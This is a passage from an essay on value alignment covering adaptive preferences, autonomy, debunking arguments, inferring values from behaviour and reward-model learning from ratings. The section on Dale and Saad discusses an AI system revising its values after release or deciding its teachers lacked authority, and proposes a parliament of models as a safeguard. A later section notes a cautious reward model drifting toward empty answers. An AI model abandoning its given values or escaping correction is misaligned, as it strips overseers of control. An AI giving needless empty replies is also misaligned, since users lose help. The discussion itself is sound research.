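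Khader also warns that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. They may treat a choice between bad options as a sign of what someone wants overall. One of Nussbaum's interviewees, Vasanti, stayed with a husband who beat her. She called the abuse painful and bad, but thought of it as part of a woman's lot. She had not come to like it, and her staying shows only that she preferred the marriage to the alternatives she saw. Outsiders may also overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could leave her unsafe and without his income. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. The reviewer objects that if a woman is choosing sensibly among bad options, nothing is wrong with her preferences and there is no reason to call them adaptive. That seems right, and it means fewer cases fit the definition than the literature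 suggests.

### Adjusting to age or disability

Suppose Mara's parent walked in the hills every weekend until arthritis made it impossible, and within two years came to prefer gardening. This looks like a sensible adjustment, so a good definition should not count it against the parent.

On Elster's definition, the answer depends on whether the parent became a gardener deliberately. But few people decide to stop missing something, and a preference that formed unnoticed can serve them as well as one they cultivated. His definition works better if the parent now insists that the hills were always overrated, since that is a false belief adopted for comfort. The fox made the same mistake, which was about the grapes rather than his own wants.

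Nussbaum's approach has trouble with a parent who says that life is no worse without the hills. If being able to move about freely is a central capability, the parent seems to deny its value. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum would have to dismiss the views of any disabled people who think their lives are going well. Begon points out that the approach may also be circular. Nussbaum wants to base the list on agreement among people with reliable preferences, but on her view people's preferences are reliable only if they already value what is on the list.

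Under Khader's definition, the parent does not have an adaptive preference, because a life spent gardening is consistent with basic flourishing. This is the right result, but it depends on somebody judging what basic flourishing includes, not on how the preference arose. Such judgements have gone badly wrong before. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes as saying that most people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was less good than being straight.

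Begon removes some of the difficulty by distinguishing preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what justice entitles her to. The fox's preference is of the first kind, since he would be better off wanting grapes and getting them, but nobody owes him any. The preferences of Sen's widows may have been only of the second kind. If the widows were giving their food to their children, perhaps so that the children could support them later, their preferences may have been rational and served their interests as well as possible. But their acceptance of hunger would still be no reason to give widows less food or health care than widowers.

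For questions of justice, Begon would set a preference aside if the person formed it without a central capability. She allows people to reject only opportunities they have had. The parent had decades in the hills, so the parent's opinion that the hills don't matter much counts. The preferences of someone deaf from birth also count, because in her view the central capability is to communicate and use the senses, which does not require hearing. Deaf people's deprivation comes from a lack of suitable schools and jobs. Severe paralysis and chronic pain are harder cases, because she thinks they unavoidably remove central capabilities. A person who has had such a condition since birth could be entirely rational in valuing her life as it is, and still have no say in whether the capability she lacks belongs on the list of central capabilities. This result is uncomfortable because few people know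 more about living without that capability.

### The charge of paternalism

Critics of the idea of adaptive preferences say that it lets comfortable people overrule poor women, disabled people and other minorities in the name of their true interests. Terlazzo separates the complaint that a government might force people to live in ways they do not want from the complaint that it might leave them free but officially refuse to recognize any worth in their view of a good life.

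Nussbaum has a good reply to the first complaint. She wants governments to guarantee opportunities that people may decline. A woman with access to education can still choose a secluded religious life. But this does not answer the second complaint, since the list still implies that someone who sees no value in an opportunity has made a mistake. Begon replies that excluding a preference from decisions about entitlements implies nothing about the person's rationality. Khader replies that officials should work out with the people concerned what would improve their lives. She admits that this approach still has difficulty with people who do not want to flourish even after such discussion.

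These replies suggest treating a value's origin differently in different decisions. If Mara has lost interest in home help because she could never afford it, a city deciding whether to fund it should not take her lack of interest as evidence that nobody needs it. An assistant helping her choose today could tell her that a subsidy now exists and let her decide. If her lack of interest has some other cause, she loses only a minute of reading, whereas booking carers against her wishes would be a much more serious mistake.

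Philosophers disagree over whether an adaptive preference is still a person's own. In the later chapter *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon counts all adaptive preferences, including rational ones, as nonautonomous. Khader (2009) argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* that treating them as failures of autonomy picks out the wrong cases, and that identifying them requires a theory of what is good for people. To settle this, we would need to know what makes any preference a person's own.

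### When a preference is one's own

Suppose Mara's brother, who ranks the care home last, secretly hires a hypnotist. Mara wakes up with a strong wish to take their parent in, and she approves of it wholeheartedly. Most people would say the wish is not really hers. But her grandmother also gave her a wish she did not ask for, so an account of autonomy needs to explain what the hypnotist did wrong.

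The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for the answer in people's desires about their own desires. Mara might want to take her parent in and want that wish to guide her, or she might find the wish a burden and want to be rid of it. For Frankfurt, a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it wholeheartedly at this higher level. This explains why an unwilling addict's craving can seem alien to him. But the hypnotised Mara's preference also counts as autonomous, because the hypnotist gave her both the wish and her approval of it. Frankfurt accepted such results, since nobody chooses the influences that form their character.

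His account faces the same difficulty in cases that don't involve hypnosis. Thomas Hill described a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves house for his career and counts her own interests as less important than his. She has no doubts about any of this. If wholehearted approval is enough for autonomy, her deference is as autonomous as anyone's ambition, and many feminist philosophers find that hard to believe.

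John Christman adds a condition about the preference's history. In his early version, a preference is authentic if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Mara would presumably have resisted the hypnotist, so the wish is not hers. But this version also rules out many good results of upbringing, such as a pianist's love of playing when she fought against lessons as a child. Christman's later version handles the pianist better, because it requires only that the person would not feel alienated from the preference if she reflected on its history now.

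The later version does less well with manipulation. Suppose the hypnotist also made Mara think that hypnosis is a fine way to acquire values. When she learns what happened, she thanks her brother. She is not alienated from the wish, so she passes. Christman also requires that a person be competent to reflect, and he could say that the hypnotist damaged this competence. But then the verdict depends mostly on how competence is defined. Paul Benson raises a related objection about ordinary social pressure. He describes a successful student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has learned to measure her worth by it. The norm is so ingrained that she would probably not have resisted it even if she had watched it develop.

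Relational accounts give other people a larger role. Some treat relationships as causes, since parents, friends and teachers can help a child develop the ability to reflect or prevent her from developing it. Others make social conditions part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that nobody can be autonomous without real power over the important choices in her life, so an enslaved person lacks autonomy whatever she thinks of her situation. Oshana's account captures something Frankfurt's misses, but it does not identify what is wrong with Mara's new wish. If Mara has money, a job and two good care homes nearby, she has all the power the account requires, even though she woke up with somebody else's plan.

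Susan Wolf's account depends on whether a person can recognise what is right. She imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grew up admiring his father and wholeheartedly shares his values. Wolf thinks JoJo is not free, because his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. But a hypnotist could give someone a decent value without damaging that ability. Andrea Westlund proposes instead that a person must be answerable to others for her commitments. On this view, even a woman who accepts a subordinate role may do so autonomously. For hypnotised Mara, Westlund's proposal suggests asking whether her wish would be affected at all if her friend pointed out that she will lose her job and that her parent would rather not move in. If nothing could change the wish, her approval of it is probably just part of what the hypnotist installed.

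Stricter accounts rule out some preferences by their content, such as a preference for subservience. The encyclopedia's entry describes an example from the philosopher Uma Narayan that challenges these accounts. Women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They say openly that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and social standing it brings. Calling them dupes would ignore that they have already weighed the costs their critics mention. Narayan concludes that a choice is autonomous if a normal adult makes it without outright coercion. That standard protects women from interference, but the choices of Hill's wife and Benson's student would probably also count as autonomous under it.

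None of these accounts gets every case right, but Christman's history and Westlund's answerability together come closest to explaining the difference between the hypnotist and the grandmother. A small child cannot assess what her grandmother tells her, so neither influence starts with reasons that Mara can evaluate. But the grandmother acted openly, and Mara later met classmates and teachers who lived differently. She could have dropped the rule, as many children do. The hypnotist hid what he was doing, and in the worst version he also controlled how she would judge it. An upbringing that did the same, by isolating a child and punishing every doubt, would be open to the same objection. Autonomy therefore comes in degrees, as most of these philosophers accept, and many ordinary upbringings fall between the grandmother's influence and the hypnotist's.

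### The argument from upbringing

Even if Mara's sense of duty is fully her own, she could be mistaken about what children owe their parents. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a small example of this worry in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a graduate student at Oxford, he had come to accept a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. He noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, mostly rejected it, though both groups knew the arguments. Cohen thought he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is not a reason to think the distinction is sound. He thought religious and political convictions raise the same problem.

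Applied to Mara, the argument runs:

1. Mara believes that grown children should take in their parents because of how her family brought her up.
2. If she had grown up elsewhere, she would believe the opposite just as firmly.
3. Upbringing does not track moral truth.
4. So she should be less confident in her belief.

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce that makes the argument tempting. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. If Mara's upbringing was like the pill, she is in the same position.

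Premise 1 is ambiguous. Mara's upbringing may have caused her belief, but it may also have given her reasons for it. She believes the earth is round because teachers told her so, and that doesn't make the belief doubtful. She may also have found new reasons since childhood, for example by watching a neighbour decline in a badly run home. The pill supplies no reasons, so premise 1 casts doubt on her belief only if nothing but her upbringing supports it today.

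Roger White argues in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that arguments of this kind get much of their force from disagreement. The counterfactual alone proves little. If Mara had bought a different newspaper, one with a misprint, she would have the wrong football score, yet she still knows the score from the paper she did buy. And she could have been brought up to reject almost any belief. Cohen should be troubled that able philosophers who knew the same arguments actually disagreed with him, whether or not he could have become one of them. If White is right, premise 2 raises the general question of how far to defer to people who seem as well placed to judge as oneself, on which philosophers disagree.

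White's objection is strong, but the origin may still add something. Someone who meets a dissenter can hope the dissenter has overlooked an argument. That is less plausible in Cohen's example, because the choice of university predicts the opinion so well. The same would be true of Mara if almost everyone from her village agreed with her and almost everyone from the next village did not. A person's family usually predicts their values much less well. In the surveys of German families on risk, for example, parents' attitudes accounted for only a small part of the variation in their children's.

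Premise 3 can mean either that Mara has no proof that upbringing leads to true moral beliefs or that she has evidence that it leads to false ones. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the common taunt that "you just believe that because" you are a liberal, a Christian or a woman. She argues that learning of such an influence should reduce a person's confidence only if it gives her a good reason, independent of the belief in question, to think she is mistaken. A manager has such a reason if she learns that she marks down identical job applications when they carry a woman's name, but someone who merely cannot prove that her family taught her reliably does not. If lacking proof were enough, she would also have to doubt her eyesight, since she cannot check it without relying on her senses at some point.

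A numerical example separates the two readings. Suppose Mara's other evidence makes the rule 50% likely to be right. If families would teach the rule with probability 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, learning it at home should raise her confidence to 60%. If they would teach it equally often either way, her upbringing does not track the truth, so it is no evidence for or against the rule and she should stay at 50%. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and Vavova's point is that this is different from knowing that they are equal.

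A rule's survival for generations doesn't show that it is right, since in Bisin and Verdier's model a trait can spread without benefiting its holders. But a family rule may reflect what earlier generations saw happen to old people whom nobody took in. Whether that makes the rule a guide to moral truth depends partly on whether moral truth is connected to how well people's lives go.

The conclusion also allows a response between keeping a belief and giving it up. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying enough to give the person a reason to investigate but doesn't justify abandoning the belief. Mara could talk to families that chose differently, or ask her parent. She does not need to treat herself as ignorant in the meantime.

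At most, the argument affects values that include a claim about what is right. Mara's enjoyment of her parent's company also comes from her upbringing, but it is not a belief and does not need to track any facts. Few people think a person should like her grandmother's cooking less because she would have liked other food if she had grown up in another country.

### The evolutionary version

The philosopher Sharon Street extended the argument from families to the whole species in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, for example by favouring those who cared for their children. If moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks about them, and selection had no connection with those truths, then our values could match them only by an extraordinary coincidence. There would be a connection if our ancestors survived because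 they could detect moral truths, but Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation, because caring for children helps spread one's genes whether or not it is morally good. She concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes, which is a claim about the nature of morality and not a reason to stop caring for children.

White's objection to the second premise about upbringing does not work as well here, since all humans share this history and there is no rival species to disagree with. But Vavova's objection to the third premise becomes stronger. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), she argues that to show that our moral beliefs are probably false, we need some idea of what the true ones are like. If we must set aside every moral belief at once, we have no such idea. The argument might then show that we cannot prove our reliability, but not that we are probably wrong.

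Arguments against particular values avoid this problem, because they leave other moral beliefs in place to judge by. Dale and Saad list several. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. François Jaquet argues that people favour their own species because of tribal tendencies, which would discredit the favouritism. Such arguments need detailed evidence about how the value arose, and they can cast doubt on more values than they should. Evolution might explain why Mara cares more about her own parent than about a stranger's, but this does not show that she is wrong to, unless we already have some reason to think that everyone's parents should matter equally to her.

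### What Dale and Saad conclude for AI

Dale and Saad argue that developers cannot ignore these arguments, even if the arguments are unsound. In the worst case, all human values would be deeply mistaken and nobody could correct them, so it would be pointless to ask which values an AI system should have. Telling the system to follow the true morality, whatever that is, would not help, because that choice also rests on a human judgement about what matters. They do not claim that this extreme argument succeeds, and they regard arguments against all moral values as arguably the least plausible kind.

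More modest arguments would still affect the choice of an alignment target. If the target is what people want, many people may want to consider evidence that a value has a bad origin. If the target is the result of a vote, the organisers must decide whose preferences to count. If people excluded AI systems with minds of their own from the vote because humans evolved to cooperate only with certain kinds of partner, that origin would count against the exclusion.

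A capable system could also come across such arguments on its own. If developers never exposed it to them in training, it might change its values after release, when mistakes matter more. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could hide the arguments, because the premises are scattered through enormous amounts of text. A system that noticed that they were missing might infer that its developers had something to hide. Training it to accept every such argument would quickly make its values unstable, but training it to accept only good ones would be difficult, because philosophers disagree about which are good and the system might draw the wrong lesson from its examples. If it learned to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, it might dismiss the importance of friends and family for the same reason, which would make it a bad assistant for Mara.

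The argument that a value is suspect because it came from upbringing applies directly to an AI system, since humans chose its initial values and often influence each other's values in ways that have little to do with truth. The system might conclude that its teachers had no authority to teach it.

Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, and that people be able to correct them. They reason that a safe system could become dangerous by accepting a bad argument about evolution, while accepting a sound one would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. This is persuasive as long as the starting values are tolerable, but a cautious system whose values contain a serious error would keep that error until somebody noticed it.

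To build in this caution, they propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. In their illustration, developers take three copies of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and train one to reason as a utilitarian, one as a follower of strict moral rules and one as a defender of common sense. The developers show all three made-up evidence that the human belief that early death is bad is just a product of evolution. The three then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The design passes if at least one votes no.

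The proposal depends on the members making different mistakes. If each had a 10% chance of falling for a bad argument, independently of the others, all three would fall for it only one time in a thousand. Copies of one model share most of their training, so they may well fall for the same arguments, and the risk of all three doing so could then be close to 10%. Dale and Saad suggest also varying the design and training data, and keeping the members from influencing each other. They admit that the approach suits decisions in which doing nothing is safe, which excludes driving on a motorway. They describe experiments that could test the approach but report none, so their paper gives no evidence of how often a real system would change its values after reading such an argument, or whether a parliament would help.

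### Mara's sense of duty

Mara's belief that children should take in their parents may have begun as a way of making the best of things. Perhaps there was no care home nearby in her grandmother's day, and families took pride in what they had to do anyway. But although Mara formed the belief in a narrow setting, she has since visited a care home and knows people who use one, so it would be wrong to dismiss the belief as an adaptive preference. Her lack of interest in having carers visit the home is more doubtful if she has never been able to afford them, and a subsidised trial would be a fair test.

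The belief also seems to be her own. Suppose she thinks back to how her grandmother taught it to her and feels grateful. Her dread does not count against the belief being hers, because it is about broken sleep and heavy lifting rather than how she came to hold the belief. She can defend it to her friend, and would drop it if her parent clearly preferred the care home. If her relatives threatened to cut her off for choosing the care home, she would be less free to act on any change of mind. On Oshana's account this would reduce her autonomy, but the threat alone would not make the belief alien to her.

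Learning the belief at home does not give Mara a reason to think it is false. But suppose she remembers that her family expected this only of daughters. She has good reasons, independent of that rule, to think that sex should not decide who gives up a job. So she has grounds to doubt that the duty falls on her alone, though not that her parent is owed care. Her brother, who has always assumed that Mara would stop working, has more to reconsider than she does.

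## Whether values can be read off choices and ratings

Even if Mara's sense of duty is her own and well founded, an AI system still has to find out that she has it. The evidence its developers have is mostly the choices people make and the ratings they give to a system's answers. To infer a person's values from either, developers have to assume something about how those values lead to her choices or ratings.

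In the forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates the problem with a simple agent that keeps pressing one button. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to a second button, and if the outsider presses X again, it switches back. After many turns it shuts down. This describes the agent completely but doesn't settle what it values. Perhaps it values pressing the first button, and the outsider is manipulating it, as a surgeon might by operating on someone's brain against their will. Perhaps it values pressing the second, and the outsider is correcting it, or freeing it from something like a tiresome social obligation. Or perhaps pressing X changes its values, and it always does what it currently wants.

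Some commenters replied that the question makes no sense for such an agent. One compared it to a retractable pen, which stops leaving marks when someone presses its button. Another would apply the idea of reward only to systems that predict the results of their actions and pick the best, as chess programs do. That restriction seems fair, but the ambiguity remains even for these systems. A chess program that guards its bishops too carefully may aim to keep them, or it may aim to win and overestimate what a bishop is worth. People are ambiguous in the same way. If Mara favours the care home until her aunt phones, then favours the spare room, the call may have reminded her of something she cares about, put pressure on her, or changed what she wants.

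### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

The general result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's policy is a complete description of what she would do in every situation, and the paper assumes that an observer knows it perfectly. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her reasoning, including her biases. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit her policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

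The first step of the argument is that any reward function can match a person's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. For example, a reward function that gives Mara the highest score for abandoning her parent can be paired with a planner that ignores the scores and does exactly what Mara does. This pair predicts all her behaviour correctly, so nothing she does could be evidence against it.

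Suppose, for a small example, that Mara picks the care home whenever she has just seen a price list, and the spare room whenever she has just seen a family photograph. At least five readings fit:

| What Mara values | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| The home after a price list, the spare room after a photograph | She picks what she values most |
| The spare room after a price list, the home after a photograph | She picks what she values least |
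| Nothing | She acts as she does whatever she values |
| The spare room, always | She picks what she values most, unless a price list misleads her |
| The home, always | She picks what she values most, unless a photograph misleads her |

In the first reading she is fully rational, in the second fully anti-rational, and in the third indifferent. The first reading is not absurd here, because a preference can depend on context. Applied to her whole life, though, it implies that she has never made a mistake. For example, she must have wanted to be locked out on the day she forgot her keys. A psychologist would take the last two readings seriously, but they imply different answers about where her parent should live.

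Researchers already knew of other reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward function. Doubling every score would not change what a person does, but this ambiguity is harmless because her ranking stays the same. Watching her in too few situations can also leave several reward functions possible, and the solution is to watch her in more. More observation does not help here, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

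An engineer can use either of two physical theories that make identical predictions, but an assistant that acts on a person's reward function needs the right one, even if others predict the person's behavior equally well. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the physics case with a hypothetical theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. For reward functions, one commenter gives the example of a coffee drinker who might prefer to drink less but cannot wake up without it. An AI system that treated the coffee as a mistake would help the person cut down. A system that reasoned the same way could treat never having tried heroin as the mistake, since people who try it then behave as if they want it.

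An assistant with no further assumptions cannot avoid the problem by hedging either. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. For example, the assistant might pick the spare room with probability *q* and the home otherwise. It would then be wrong with probability *q* if Mara wants the home and 1 − *q* if she wants the spare room. At least one of these probabilities is always a half or more.

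### Why the simplest reading is not the sensible one

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The silly readings are among the simplest by this measure, so Occam's razor doesn't rule them out.

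Suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits Mara has 10,000 lines. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces Mara's behaviour, so a program for her behaviour alone needs at most a few more lines. The fully rational reading adds a few lines to that program, which score whatever she does as 1 and everything else as 0, and a planner that picks the highest score. The anti-rational reading adds two minus signs. The indifferent reading sets all the scores to zero and lets the planner copy her behaviour. All three are within a handful of lines of the shortest possible explanation, so any sensible reading can be at most that much shorter.

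Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible reading would be much longer, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in a given person. This part of the argument is a conjecture. But even if the sensible reading were the simplest of all, one could reverse the sign of its reward function and have the planner reverse it back. The result would be a reading with the opposite values that fits equally well and is hardly any longer.

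The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible reading of Mara. The result therefore assumes a language in which basic steps, such as picking the highest score, can be written as short programs. Most ordinary languages meet that condition. The problem remains even if slow programs are penalised.

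### What the observer has to add

To infer Mara's values from her behaviour, an observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot deduce these assumptions from behaviour alone. People must already share many of them, since they judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree.

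Looking inside the brain helps only if the observer can tell what its parts do. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards lose only to four tens, and she calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has them. These opposite motives lead to the same move. A printout of her reasoning would show which one she had if it labelled one step "estimate the odds from the cards" and another "read Bob's face", but brains have no labels. In practice, her friends could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, and would interpret what they saw using their ordinary assumptions about people.

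The main objection to the result rests on those ordinary assumptions. People mostly succeed at simple tasks they attempt, so when Mara makes her parent a sandwich, she presumably wanted to make one. That assumption rules out the anti-rational reading. People also learn. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines a small child who is offered a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket the first time, and cries. If by the fiftieth time the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, an observer can infer a preference without assuming the child was rational at the start. In a discussion after a later talk by Armstrong, Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, suggested that the result relies on too thin a notion of preference, since preferring something usually makes a person more inclined to choose it.

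Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is needed and that such assumptions rule out a huge number of possibilities, but he argued that they don't rule out nearly enough. He seems right about the cases that matter most for Mara. Everyone can agree that she does not want to harm her parent and still disagree about whether price lists or photographs mislead her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

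The result shows that someone has to supply part of the answer, perhaps without realising it. It does not show that people have no values, or that systems cannot learn from behaviour. In Armstrong's example, a programmer's clickbait filter has removed an article that is “obviously” not clickbait. The programmer regards the correction as fixing a bug, but is adding personal values to the system. This works tolerably well because people's values are similar. It would work less well if the programmer had to decide whether Mara's guilt about care homes was a bias.

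### Economists in search of true preferences

Behavioural economists face a similar problem when they want to measure welfare by people's preferences but find that those preferences depend on irrelevant details. Many treat the effect of such details as a mistake, try to work out what the person would have chosen without it, and use that to measure her welfare. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They call it preference purification, after a phrase used by the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

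One version closely resembles splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward. The economists Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments were inconsistent. They propose fitting the answers with a model that allows for biases, such as giving too much weight to losses. The doctor then sets the bias terms to what they would be for a perfectly consistent person and follows the resulting preferences. The model of bias serves as the planner, and its user has to decide which terms are bias and which belong to the patient's values.

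That decision is easy in some cases. Households often fail to choose the cheapest energy supplier when tariffs are complicated. Every supplier sells the same energy, so these households would clearly rather pay less. Other cases have no clear standard for judging which choice is mistaken. In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and could then sell it for the same sums. The median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. The gap looks irrational, since both groups could go home with the same things, but it does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

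Infante and colleagues then question whether removing someone's errors would leave one answer about which option is better for him. In their example, Joe takes cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently and fruit when it displays the fruit prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, so he knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. Those facts may still not settle which option is better for him, because no known formula converts enjoyment and health into a single score. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever option he feels drawn to. Since he has Joe's feelings, that is the option displayed prominently, so his choices depend on the display too.

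If a rational person must always have a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and studying Joe would not reveal what he would invent. According to Infante and colleagues, economists who use the method picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. But rational choice also needs a psychological explanation, and nobody has identified the mental process that would produce the inner agent's complete and consistent preferences.

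Armstrong and Mindermann ask how an observer could identify a person's reward function. Infante and colleagues go further by doubting that there is always a context-free ranking to identify. Mara's hesitation between the home and the spare room could be like Joe's between the cake and the fruit. If so, an assistant that removed the influence of price lists and photographs would not find the true preference it expected.

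Supporters of purification have answers. After Hausman replied, Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the guiding idea by separating two notions of rationality. Procedural rationality is usually understood to concern how well a person reasons, and structural rationality to concern whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist can describe what it would take for Mara's attitudes to fit together without making the implausible claim that a flawless reasoner is hidden inside her. But this may not produce a unique answer, since a student could make the mug valuations consistent by raising one, lowering the other, or moving both to a value in between.

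### What a reward model learns from ratings

Companies that train language models rely less on watching what people do in their lives than on asking them to compare answers. Comparisons seem to avoid the problem of the planner, because raters report directly which answer they prefer. But a reward model also needs an assumption about how raters' values lead to their reports. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

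exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If they are equal, a rater picks each answer half the time. She picks A 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. The model thus assumes a planner that usually picks the better answer and makes more mistakes when the answers are close. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that this recovers the true values when the data follow the model.

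Now suppose that the raters want different things. A user asks about caring for an ageing parent. Answer A gives warm encouragement, and answer B explains how to apply for financial help. Of the raters, 60% can afford care and slightly prefer A, valuing it at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40% cannot afford care, and value B at 1 and A at 0. Each rater picks the answer she values more. The average values are:

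- for A, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36
- for B, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70

B is worth almost twice as much on average, but the dataset records only that A won 60% of the comparisons. The fitted rewards must reproduce that share, so they differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in favour of A. More ratings would make this figure more precise without changing it. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to encourage people and leave out the financial help.

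The same thing can happen when Mara is the only rater. Suppose that on 60% of days she is rested and slightly prefers the encouragement, and on the other 40% she has been up all night with her parent and wants only the practical advice. If her values on those days match those of the two groups, and nobody records how she slept, the dataset is identical to theirs. The reward model again gives A the higher score, even on days when A is worth nothing to her. If the developers had recorded her sleep, they could have trained the system to give each answer on the days she prefers it.

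### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the ratings but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater is, her mood, or the instructions she received. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

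They prove that a model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other answers. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which others the developers include. If the developers add a vague answer C to the example, the 60% might rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% might rank them B, C, A. A would then win 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B would win 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The model would now give B the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

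The 60% could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B would then win only 40% of its comparisons against either A or C, and A would rank first again. Raters who care about the outcome therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under this rule.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, as when raters are tired and sometimes misjudge, the learned ranking still generally matches the average values. The ranking can be wrong when the context affects some answers more than others, as money does in the example. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average. Suppose the 40% valued A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. Every comparison would come out as before, but the averages would now be 0.52 for A and 0.50 for B, reversing their order.

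The average is not always the right thing to recover either. Anyone who adds up values from different people, or from Mara on different days, has to assume that those values share a scale, and comparisons don't provide one. Averages also give more influence to people who feel more strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

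Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of values for each answer. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects the ratings. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons came from raters asked to choose the more helpful answer and half from raters asked to choose the less harmful one. The content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated value for a model trained on one half and 77% for a model trained on the other, but only 53% for a model trained on both. The method therefore detected the mixture without labels showing which instruction the raters had received.

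They also tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. With a second version of their model, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68% to 66%. These figures describe the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a finished chatbot.

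This kind of caution works well for requests for dangerous information, where refusing does little harm, but less well for Mara's question. People disagree about whether she should take her parent in or choose a care home, so advice to do either would have a wide range, and a cautious system might prefer an empty answer that offends nobody.

### Remedies for disagreement between raters

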